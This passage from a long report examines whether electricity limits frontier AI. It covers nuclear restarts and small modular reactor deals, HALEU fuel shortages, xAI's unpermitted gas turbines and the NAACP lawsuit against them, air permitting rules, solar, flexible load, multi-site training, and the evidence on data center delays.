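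The NRC plans to issue its approvals before January 2028, about a year before the restart, so the repairs will probably determine when the reactor restarts. The same happened at Palisades, where a year passed between the main approvals and the first fuel. The NRC could still delay the restart if its inspectors find a serious defect, or if NextEra holds back some spending until it has the approvals.

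NextEra gave up four planned solar farms to seek a grid connection for the Duane Arnold nuclear plant. It had agreements to connect the solar farms, which were near the plant, but said it could not find a customer for them. In August 2025, FERC let NextEra combine those agreements with one that the nuclear plant still held, under a MISO procedure for replacing old generators. Without the solar agreements, NextEra might have had to join a MISO queue in which study cycles were taking three to four years. The final connection agreement was still outstanding in June 2026, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*.

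A lawyer for Beyond Nuclear, which opposes the restart, complained that the plant would supply "just" Google. The cooperative would also get a share, but the concern about who benefits is reasonable. Google is building one data center in Cedar Rapids and has proposed another beside the plant. If the two data centers use as much electricity as the reactor produces, other customers in Iowa will have no more than before, though they will be better off than if Google had built the data centers without the restart.

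### The agreements for small modular reactors

Few other closed American reactors are intact enough to restart, so companies that want more nuclear power after 2030 need uprates or new plants. The buyers in the four most publicized small modular reactor agreements have each committed to much less than the headline figure.

| Buyer and developer | Firmest commitment | Options and goals | First power promised | NRC stage |
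|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos | 50 MW from one plant in Tennessee | 500 MW in total by 2035 | 2030 | Construction permit issued in 2024 |
| Amazon and X-energy | Investment in X-energy and early work on 320 MW in Washington State | 640 MW more at the site; 5 GW nationwide by 2039 | Early 2030s | No construction permit |
| Meta and TerraPower | Development funding for two reactors, 690 MW | Rights to the output of six more, 2.1 GW | 2032 | No construction permit for these units |
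| Meta and Oklo | Advance payments toward a campus in Ohio | Up to 1.2 GW by 2034 | 2030 | No license |

Google's agreement includes the only firm purchase of electricity by a utility. In August 2025, TVA agreed to buy up to 50 MW from Hermes 2, Kairos's planned demonstration plant in Oak Ridge, and Google will claim the power for its data centers in the region. Kairos redesigned the plant for the deal, replacing two reactors with one and raising the output from 28 MW, so the permit it received in 2024 covers a somewhat different plant. The other 450 MW comes from a framework Google and Kairos signed in 2024 for a series of later plants, which is meant to give Kairos enough prospective orders to build the same design repeatedly.

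Amazon led a funding round of about $500 million for X-energy in 2024 and is paying for early work by Energy Northwest, a public power agency that would own the Washington plant. Amazon has the right to buy the output of the first four reactors. Energy Northwest may add eight more, whose power could go to Amazon or to local utilities. The Washington reactors need a separate permit from the one X-energy has for Dow's Long Mott plant, although the NRC can reuse much of its work on the design.

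Meta has a similar contract with TerraPower, under which it helps fund preparations for two reactors and has rights to power from six more if the project goes ahead. All eight would come after TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, whose schedule has already slipped by about four years.

Oklo has the largest gap between its promises and its record. It has never built a power reactor, and the NRC rejected its first license application in January 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Meta's advance payments should help Oklo buy fuel for the first phase in Ohio, but to deliver 1.2 GW by 2034, Oklo would have to go from no reactors to a plant the size of a large conventional one in eight years. Its 2024 framework with Switch, a data center company, covers ten times as much, 12 GW by 2044, but is not binding. Headlines that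 added it to firm purchases greatly overstated how much nuclear power the industry had ordered.

A technology company has good reasons to sign an agreement like this even if it doubts the schedule. An option costs little compared with a plant, and if the reactor is late, the company can run its data centers on other power. The developer would struggle to borrow without a customer, because lenders want evidence that someone will buy the electricity.

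### Fuel for reactors that do not yet exist

All four developers need HALEU, the more highly enriched fuel whose shortage delayed TerraPower's first plant. The Energy Department has estimated that American developers could need more than 40 metric tons of it by 2030. The main American source, a small Centrus plant in Piketon, Ohio, produced about 900 kilograms in a year and would take more than four decades to produce 40 tons at that rate.

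Enriching uranium to this level is not especially difficult for a company that can already make ordinary fuel, because most of the work goes into getting from natural uranium to 5%. The difficulty is commercial, since an enrichment company does not want to spend billions of dollars on a factory for reactors that may never open, while a reactor developer struggles to raise money without a fuel contract.

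The federal government is trying to break that deadlock. In 2025, it promised uranium from its own stocks to several developers, including TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy's fuel subsidiary. In January 2026, it awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment. The government's uranium may be enough to start a few reactors, and new factories could supply more in the early 2030s. A buildout of several gigawatts by 2035 would need those factories to open on time, since every reactor requires a large first load of fuel and then regular refueling.

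TVA's plant at Clinch River avoids this problem by using ordinary fuel. The best-known small modular reactor project in the United States also did, but it still failed.

### NuScale and the cost of going first

In January 2023, NuScale, an Oregon company, became the first to get NRC certification for a small modular reactor design. Its first customer was UAMPS, a group of local utilities mostly in Utah. They planned six reactors with a total capacity of 462 MW at the Idaho National Laboratory, with the first due in 2029. The Energy Department had agreed to contribute up to about $1.4 billion.

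The same month, UAMPS learned that the estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The new estimate was about $20,000 per kilowatt, roughly ten times what Constellation expects to spend per kilowatt at Crane. The target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. Higher interest rates and more expensive steel caused part of the increase. The towns and cooperatives in UAMPS could withdraw, and those that stayed had signed up for only about a quarter of the output. NuScale and UAMPS canceled the project in November 2023, before they had applied for a license to build at the site.

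The first plant of any design is expensive because its owner pays for engineering, supplier qualification and mistakes that later owners avoid. If the cost per plant falls by 10% every time the number of plants doubles, and the first costs $4 billion, the second costs $3.6 billion, the fourth about $3.2 billion and the eighth about $2.9 billion. Every buyer would prefer the eighth plant, but the price falls only if someone buys the earlier ones, which is why a company like Google tries to order a whole series. The 10% is only an assumption, and costs have risen in some nuclear programs as more plants were built.

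A high electricity price may not stop the new deals, because AI companies can probably tolerate a price that small towns could not. The increase from $58 to $89 would add about $270 million a year to the electricity bill of a 1 GW campus running at full power, far less than the $5 billion or more that a one-year delay could cost the same campus at the Carnegie Endowment's rate.

A normal purchase contract leaves the risk of construction overruns with the developer and its lenders, because the buyer pays only for electricity it receives. If a $4 billion plant ends up costing $8 billion, they absorb the loss unless the buyer has agreed to share it. Lenders are wary because the two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than twice their original estimate. Investment and advance payments from Amazon and Meta reduce this risk during development, but neither company has publicly promised to cover overruns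 on a whole plant.

### How much could run by 2028, 2030 and 2035

A reasonable forecast counts only new electricity, leaves out most options, and allows for delays. The table below includes Palisades and the three plants that received permits in 2026, because they add to the supply even though no AI company has bought their output.

| New capacity running by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
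| Restarts | 1.6 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Uprates | close to 0 | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Plants with 2026 construction permits | 0 | 0 | 1.0 GW |
| New reactors for technology companies | 0 | 0.05 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Total | 1.6 GW | about 2.8 GW | about 5.8 GW |

The figures for restarts are the most reliable. The uprate figure for 2030 assumes that Constellation and Vistra finish about a third of their planned work by then. The 2035 figure in the last row assumes that the Kairos plant, Amazon's first four reactors and Meta's first two TerraPower reactors all operate by that date. This is fairly generous, since none has started producing power, but the figure excludes Oklo and later Kairos plants.

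Restarts and uprates would still provide about 3.8 GW if none of the new designs works commercially by 2035. The total would be a little over 10 GW if all the companies met their targets and the buyers used all their options. The lower figure is much more believable, given the history of Kemmerer, Vogtle and the Utah project.

These projects will add useful amounts of electricity, but slowly by the standards of AI. Palisades and Crane together will produce 1,640 MW, slightly less than the roughly 1,740 MW that Colossus 2 in Memphis would need to run all its current equipment at once, including cooling and electrical losses.

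### Is licensing the obstacle?

People who want faster nuclear licensing can point to real delays. Oklo lost years after the NRC denied its first application over missing information, whoever was to blame for the omissions. Lenders often wait for a license before they commit, so a slow review can also delay financing and orders for parts. Regulation can slow construction too. At Vogtle in 2012, workers had installed steel reinforcement that differed from the approved design, and the owners had to get the license changed before they could pour the concrete. The NRC's review times don't reflect the costs that such rules add to a plant.

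An instant license would not have helped the four projects with the most progress much. Palisades has had its main approvals for more than 15 months and is still not producing electricity. NuScale had a certified design but lost its customers over the price. Dow and TVA both hold construction permits but have not committed to a start date. For new designs, builders' inexperience, the HALEU shortage and uncertainty over who pays for cost overruns all look like larger obstacles than NRC review time, at least now that reviews take less than two years.

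Both sides of this argument tend to overlook grid access. Crane and Duane Arnold each needed a waiver from FERC because the ordinary interconnection rules threatened to delay them, and each took over interconnection rights from projects that no longer needed them. Constellation, which owns Crane, called its case "a one-time opportunity." A developer building a new reactor on a new site will seldom have spare rights to transfer. It can avoid a delay by applying early, since a five-year wait for a connection fits within the time needed to license and build a first plant. But it then has to pay deposits and commit to a site years before it knows whether the reactor will work.

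## Getting power without waiting: on-site gas, flexible demand and split training

A developer that cannot wait years for a full grid connection can generate power on site with gas or with solar panels and batteries, promise to use less grid power when supply is short, or spread its computers over several smaller sites. If any of these works quickly enough at the scale of a frontier campus, the grid connection is a weaker chokepoint.

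Cost seldom rules out these options, because the chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as its power, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Speed, scale and the approvals still required matter more.

### Gas turbines and the wait for them

In a gas turbine, burning gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. A simple-cycle plant releases the hot exhaust into the air and typically turns 35–40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, which raises the share to around 60%, but the plant takes longer to build. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that are small and quick to install. Developers usually run them in simple-cycle plants.

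A smaller simple-cycle plant takes 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and a larger combined-cycle plant takes 36 to 48 months, according to Epoch AI. In a handful of federal examples, aeroderivative plants cost over 50% more than combined-cycle ones. The hypothetical 1 GW campus is due to open in two years, so a simple-cycle plant would be ready in time only if a manufacturer started on the order almost immediately.

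That is unlikely for a new customer. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make about 85% of the world's gas turbines, had 116 GW under contract in July 2026 and planned to produce about 20 GW a year. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova's deliveries now stretch to 2031 and that Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW. The wait may be shorter than it looks, because 63 of GE Vernova's 116 GW are reservations for a place in the production schedule (GE Vernova, 2026), and some of those customers may never place a firm order. An AI company could also buy another customer's place.

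GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. Data centers account for about 20% of GE Vernova's contracts. If they took the same share of 200 GW, they would get 40 GW. A campus that relies entirely on its own gas plants needs 30–70% more capacity than its demand, so 40 GW of turbines could support about 24 to 31 GW of such campuses worldwide. The real figure could be higher, because AI accounted for 65% of Siemens's latest orders and utilities also buy turbines to serve data centers.

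Turbine prices have risen with demand. Utility Dive reports that in October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, agreed that an analyst's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt for American orders fairly reflected the market. At that price, the 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for a 1 GW campus would cost $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion. A one-year delay could cost the campus more than $5 billion, so buying the turbines would be worthwhile if they saved the developer a year.

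A developer can get turbines sooner by renting them or buying a used plant. xAI has done both, and had a gas plant taken apart overseas and shipped to the United States. But rental units and used plants are limited, so xAI's success does not mean that ten other companies could do the same.

### xAI in Memphis: 122 days, but without a permit

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, is the best evidence that a developer can avoid the wait for the grid. The company had 140 MW running in 122 days, at a time when the grid could supply only 8 MW. It also ran turbines without an air permit for about a year.

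The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the project, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. xAI's plans became public on June 5, 2024, and the turbines began arriving soon after. The county health department had no permits on file on August 1. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but aerial photographs that April showed 35 on the site, and thermal images showed more than 30 running. The company removed the extra turbines after the NAACP, a civil rights group, threatened to sue, and the county approved the other 15 on July 2.

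The permit took about six months from application to approval. If xAI had applied on the day of the announcement and the county had worked at the same pace, the permit would have arrived in December 2024, and xAI could then have installed the turbines. Following the rules would probably have added several months to the 122 days, but the project would still have been much faster than one that waited years for grid upgrades.

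The turbines may have harmed people living nearby. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for *TIME* and found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, was 3% higher after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. Ostrovsky describes a spike in the neighborhoods around the site. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the turbines' effect from those of traffic, weather and other industry, though an average can also obscure much worse air on particular days.

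xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale for Colossus 2. In July 2025, an affiliate bought an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The state regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines in August 2025 and had 69 by July 2026, and it did not have to tell the state when it added more, as Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports.

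xAI applied for a permit for the permanent 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant in January 2026 and received it eight weeks later. About 20 turbines were already running by then, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. SELC called the three weeks between the public hearing and the approval "an absurdly short timeline." The equipment has taken longer than the permit. In July, the state let xAI run 13 of the temporary turbines past their 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent ones.

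The permanent plant should be much cleaner for its size. The NAACP estimates that 27 of the temporary turbines, with a capacity of 495 MW, could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 3.4 tons per megawatt. According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, xAI's application for the permanent plant lists a little over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants, or about 1.1 tons per megawatt. The comparison is rough because these are estimates of potential emissions from opposing sides of a dispute. Still, it suggests that requiring a permit can reduce a project's pollution as well as delay it.

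### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution rules in court. The Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security." On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the suit (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

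On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit, ruling that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise but said the state's opinion did not bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue and does not settle what xAI will have to pay. The federal government has also asked an appeals court to pause the suit. xAI supported that request with a brief saying that the military relies on xAI's chatbot, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

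The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, a year of fines could reach $1.2 billion. At the Carnegie Endowment's rate, delaying 495 MW of data center capacity for a year would cost about $2.5 billion. Even the maximum fine might therefore be cheaper than waiting, so an order to turn off the turbines, which the NAACP has requested, would be a much stronger deterrent.

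### How an air permit becomes the main approval

An off-grid campus with its own gas plant needs no interconnection study. It still needs county approval and a gas supply, which may require a new pipeline, but the air permit usually determines when it can legally run. A plant large enough to count as a major source of pollution needs the permit before construction. The developer has to model how the pollution would spread and propose equipment to control it, and the Clean Air Act gives the regulator up to a year to decide on a complete application.

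The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum standards for the equipment. Under the rule in EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), the limits on nitrogen oxides in the exhaust depend on a turbine's size and use:

| New gas turbine | Limit, in parts per million |
|---|---|
| Large, running more than 45% of the time | 5 |
| Medium, running more than 45% of the time | 15 |
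| Small | 25 |
| Temporary, small or medium | 25 |

The large turbines need a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, while the others can meet their limits by controlling how the fuel burns. A developer that installs dozens of small turbines therefore faces a looser federal standard than one that installs a few large ones, although the permit for the whole plant can be stricter.

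A temporary turbine can stay for up to 24 months, and its owner cannot extend that limit by replacing it with another. EPA also exempted portable turbines, but the exemption will not apply until EPA sets separate emissions standards for them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. If EPA sets those standards, other developers may be able to use trailer-mounted turbines much as xAI has.

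EPA is also trying to reduce permitting delays. In May 2026, it proposed letting developers start building the non-polluting parts of a project before the permit arrives, according to Guillén's *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants* (2026). The polluting equipment would still need a permit, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer could build the computer halls during a six-month permit review and lose little or no time.

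### Off-grid solar and batteries

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines, since the United States can make or import about as many panels as it can install. The slow parts are installation, permits and the grid connection. A late-2024 proposal described by Epoch AI would avoid the grid connection by giving each data center its own solar farm and batteries, with some gas for backup. According to the proposal, the Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of such projects, each supplying 100 MW to 1 GW.

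Their estimate of about two years for a large project seems optimistic. They allowed one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, which adds up to two to four years unless the stages overlap.

The 1 GW campus would need about 5 GW of solar panels, based on Epoch AI's method of dividing solar capacity by five to estimate how much data center demand it can support. At 30 square kilometers per gigawatt, the panels would cover 150 square kilometers, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Their capacity would equal an eighth of all the solar installed in the country in 2024. The Southwest has the land, but the developer would have to assemble a site that size and get approval from the county, or from a federal agency if the land is public.

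The batteries are a harder problem, because the campus would need at least 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to run through a 14-hour winter night. Grid batteries usually run for only a few hours at full output. The United States added about 20 GW of battery capacity between 2024 and 2025. If those batteries last four hours each, together they could power five or six such campuses through the night.

Several cloudy days would still empty the batteries, so a developer would have to add more batteries or rely on gas. Gas backup would again require an air permit, though for a plant that runs much less often. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

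### Flexible load: the 76 GW estimate

A data center on the grid may be able to start sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand is highest. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the worst hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that this spare capacity could serve about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%.

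A 1 GW campus running at full power would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, and 0.25% of that is about 22 gigawatt-hours. The developer could save that much by shutting the whole campus for 22 hours. The researchers expected partial cuts spread over about 85 hours, which would reduce the campus's power use by an average of about 260 MW. The campus would run at about 740 MW during those hours and at full power for the rest of the year.

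Deeper cuts bring diminishing returns. Quadrupling the cut to 1% of customers' annual use would increase the room for new demand from 76 GW to only 126 GW, because each additional gigawatt pushes demand above the limit in more hours.

The lost computing time costs far less than a delay would. If the campus costs $30 billion, a figure Epoch AI uses, and the owner spreads that cost over five years, leaving 0.25% of it idle wastes about $15 million a year. A one-year delay would cost hundreds of times more.

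Operators can slow the chips down, postpone less urgent jobs, or save a training run's progress and resume it later, as they already do when chips fail. A service that millions of people are using is harder to slow down, but a company with several data centers can send some requests to another region.

Trials so far support the idea on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most important jobs on schedule. That nearly matched the average cut in the Duke estimate, but the cluster used less than 1 MW. Google has agreed to reduce demand when needed at data centers in Indiana and Tennessee, which shows that a large company will accept the terms. A severe heat wave would better test whether data centers make the cuts when a whole region needs them.

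The Duke estimate compares new demand with each region's past peaks but does not check whether the local lines can carry the power. If the substation beside the campus can deliver only 100 MW, spare power plants elsewhere in the region will not help. The average also does not show the worst hours, when a customer may have to cut far more than a quarter of its demand, possibly for several days in a row. Epoch AI, which is optimistic about flexible demand, doubts that anyone can predict how it would work at close to 100 GW.

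Planners also have to be sure that the customer will reduce its demand, because they will not have built enough capacity to serve it if it doesn't. Some data centers would switch to backup generators instead of slowing their computers. The 1 GW campus would have to run its generators for the equivalent of 22 hours a year at full output. Diesel generators on that scale could cross the Clean Air Act's 100-ton threshold within hours, so the developer might need cleaner generators or a much stricter air permit.

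### Training one model at several sites

The largest training runs could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, according to Epoch AI. The largest American power plant can produce only about 7 GW. A company could instead split a training run across ten 1 GW sites linked by fiber-optic cable, or across many sites of 100 or 200 MW. Existing substations have enough spare capacity for one of these smaller sites far more often than for a 1 GW site.

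In the simplest version, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. At each step, each site calculates slightly different changes to the model's internal numbers. The sites exchange and average these changes, then apply the result, so all the copies stay identical.

The exchange can take a long time because the models are large. A model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of changes per step. A connection that carries one terabit per second needs 16 seconds to send them. If the calculations for each step take 20 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange, they sit idle for 16 of every 36 seconds. Distance adds very little delay, since light travels 1,000 kilometers through fiber in about five thousandths of a second.

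Companies can build faster connections, compress the data, or send it while the chips work on something else. They can also let each site train alone for a while between exchanges. With one exchange every 100 steps, the sites in this example would spend less than 1% of their time waiting. But the sites' copies of the model become more different in the meantime, and the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

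In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tested this approach with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and trained a model about as well as the ordinary method. The models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, so the result does not show how much a frontier run would lose. Google also trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers that year, so developers can split a frontier run between sites when the connections are fast enough.

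A company may not need to split its largest training run. Most research computing goes to experiments, which can run at separate sites with little communication between them. Serving users is also easy to divide, because each request needs only one site.

### Which approvals remain

| Alternative | Approvals it avoids | Approvals that remain or take their place |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas, off the grid | Grid study and utility contract | County approval, a major air permit and possibly a pipeline permit |
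| Off-grid solar with gas backup | Grid study and utility contract | County or federal approval for a much larger site, and an air permit for the backup plant |
| Flexible load | None, but it may not have to wait for every upgrade | Grid study, and a utility contract that sets when and how far the customer must cut |
| Training at several sites | None, but each connection is smaller | County approval, grid study and air permit at every site |

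On-site gas is the only one of these options that developers have already used to run a frontier data center largely without the grid. Developers who choose it wait for turbines and an air permit instead of the utility. The permit took xAI eight weeks in one state and six months in another, but the Clean Air Act lets neighbors challenge the plant in court after it is running. Many developers will still need the utility's approval eventually, because they will want a grid connection so that they can buy power that is usually cheaper and keep fewer spare turbines.

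Flexible load and split training leave the utility in control of the connection. They help most where the utility has some capacity now but not enough to supply a full-size campus every hour of the year. A developer that divides a 1 GW project equally among ten sites may also need approval from up to ten county boards. If one board refused, the developer would lose a tenth of the project.

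## Timeline constraint: does access to power slow frontier AI?

xAI used its own turbines in Memphis to avoid some of the wait for the grid. Anyone who thinks the rest of the wait slows frontier AI has to defend four premises:

1. Better models need more computing.
2. More computing needs more electricity.
3. The electricity arrives later than developers need it.
4. Developers cannot make up for the delay in other ways, such as by using their existing computers differently.

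The link between computing and electricity is well established, but it is harder to tell how many data centers are late because of power. The argument that power slows frontier AI also leaves out some of the ways developers can make up for a delay.

### Why better models have needed more power

Models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing, a pattern described by scaling laws. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that the computing behind leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. xAI used about 20 times as much computing for Grok 3, released in February 2025, on a cluster that could draw about 150 MW. Power grew more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work per watt and training runs last longer.

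A company can match an existing model with much less computing than the original required. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with around a tenth of the computing that Meta had used for a comparable model, on a cluster that drew about 3 MW. But a leading developer can apply the same efficiency gains to a larger training run and get a better model. After DeepSeek's next model appeared, American technology companies announced large increases in AI spending for 2025, so more efficient training has not reduced the demand for power so far.

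### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI used these trends to forecast how much power the largest single training run will need. Their basic formula is:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In recent years, training compute has grown about 4-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.26-fold and the energy efficiency of chips 1.4-fold. These rates imply that the power needed for training grows about 2.27-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4), close to the 2.2-fold growth in the power of actual training clusters.

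Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It assumes that the computing used for these runs will keep growing 4.2-fold a year and that energy efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year. The higher efficiency figure depends on developers switching to less precise arithmetic, which takes less energy per calculation. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10–20% a year, because many runs already last more than 100 days and a company that trains for much longer may fall behind its competitors. Under these assumptions, power demand grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI also considered a continuation of the 2.2-fold annual trend, which would raise the power demand of a run from 100 MW to 5 GW in five years.

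The forecast estimates how much power developers would need if the trends continued. It does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much, so it cannot show that a shortage is coming. Its inputs also affect one another. If training runs cannot get much longer, a developer might accept slower growth in compute instead of building a bigger cluster, and power demand would then grow more slowly than the formula implies.

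Developers could also run out of money before they run out of electricity. xAI's first Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and at the current rate of growth a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions by 2030. EPRI's paper calls fourfold annual growth unsustainable and forecasts a slowdown by the 2030s at the latest.

### How 2026 compares with the forecast

The power capacity of the largest AI site has grown 2.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every ten months, which is near the lower end of the forecast range. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year over roughly the same period, doubling every seven months. The ratio of these rates implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, the same efficiency gain that the forecasters found for leading chips. The growth rate for computing is uncertain because it is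 based on only ten records. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect possible errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

The largest sites are ahead of the forecast in absolute terms. Colossus 2 would draw about 1.7 GW with all its current equipment running, and in the forecast no single training run needs that much until about 2028. SpaceXAI may never use the whole site for one run, though, since Epoch AI also lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of the site.

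The forecasters' estimate of American AI capacity already looks low. They put it at 5 GW in mid-2025 and thought it could pass 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's later chip count implies a little over 20 GW by the end of 2025, although it includes chips that customers had bought but not yet installed.

Growth at the largest sites is likely to pause in 2027, since Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, in January 2028. If the trend since 2024 continued, the largest site would reach that level around September 2027, three to four months earlier. This delay is about as large as the uncertainty in Epoch AI's dates, and Epoch AI does not attribute it to power. Still, if a power shortage were holding the largest sites back by years, the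 delay would probably be much longer.

### How many data centers are late

In the most widely reported estimate, the data company Sightline Climate predicted in February 2026 that 30–50% of the large data centers due to open that year would be late. Developers had planned 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW, nearly three times what they built in 2025, according to Latitude Media (2026). Only 5 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

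Sightline also looked back at 2025 and found that 26% of 110 projects had missed their opening dates. This is firmer evidence than the prediction for 2026, because it measures delays that had already happened. But Sightline counts all data centers above 50 MW, including many with no connection to frontier AI, and found the worst delays among smaller and newer developers. Some of the projects may never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline analyst Olivia Wang thinks a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

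In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a dataset that competes with Sightline's. By their count, the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Many of the projects not under construction had no financing, grid study or equipment on order, and SemiAnalysis had never expected them to open before 2028. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site.

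Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those they rent. This is good evidence that the main projects were not running into unexpected trouble, but it does not show that developers met their own schedules. If SemiAnalysis always expected a project to open in 2028, it had nothing to revise when the developer missed a 2026 date.

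Satellite images suggest that some of the leading companies' projects are late too. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, which analyzes such images, found signs of possible delay at about 40% of AI data center construction sites. The projects at risk of missing their dates by more than three months include some for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies deny that they are behind schedule. Even when an image shows that a building has no cooling equipment, it doesn't show whether the owner is waiting for the equipment, for money or for the utility.

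A full count of what opened in 2026 won't be possible until the year is over. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, covers a July report by the company Currence, but the report's main figures match Sightline's from February, so it is probably not a new count. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, covers newer rental market data from the property firm CBRE, which show that capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 and that only 1.4% of it was vacant. Customers clearly want more space than developers are finishing, but the low vacancy rate does not show what is delaying the developers.

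The best-known first-hand account comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells," meaning finished buildings with power. Microsoft supplies computing to OpenAI, so the shortage probably affected frontier AI. But Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long, and the delay could have come from construction rather than the utility. Chips became scarcer in 2026, so power may no longer be the main shortage.

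### Power, equipment, money and neighbors

Sightline's 30–50% figure includes delays caused by power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, so delays due to power alone must be less common.

| Project | What went wrong | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | A 50 MW building planned to take 4 months took 10 or 11 | Late equipment and slow installation |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | 250 MW was not ready by the end of 2025 | Permits, a redesign for new chips, weather and construction |
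| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | First power could slip from 2027 to 2029 | Air permits, a gas pipeline and local opposition |

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe all three projects. Only the one in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, is clearly late because of its power supply. Oracle planned to run it on two gas plants at the site. The permit applications capped each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level at which a stricter federal permit is required. State officials found that one plant could emit 521 tons and the other 388. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the applications and instead proposed fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

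Even with fuel cells, the project still had to get gas to the site. In March, the state had refused to let a new pipeline cross its land. In May, FERC opened a full review of the pipeline because the company building it had not obtained clearance from the state's historic preservation office in time. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, while Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver to its customer in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, gas approvals will delay the project by about two years, even though Oracle avoided the wait for the grid.

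Equipment can delay a project even when every approval is in place. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing used in large transformers, and several major manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years. Buyers reserve production slots by paying in advance, so a company like Microsoft or Google is less exposed to these delays than a new developer with little cash.

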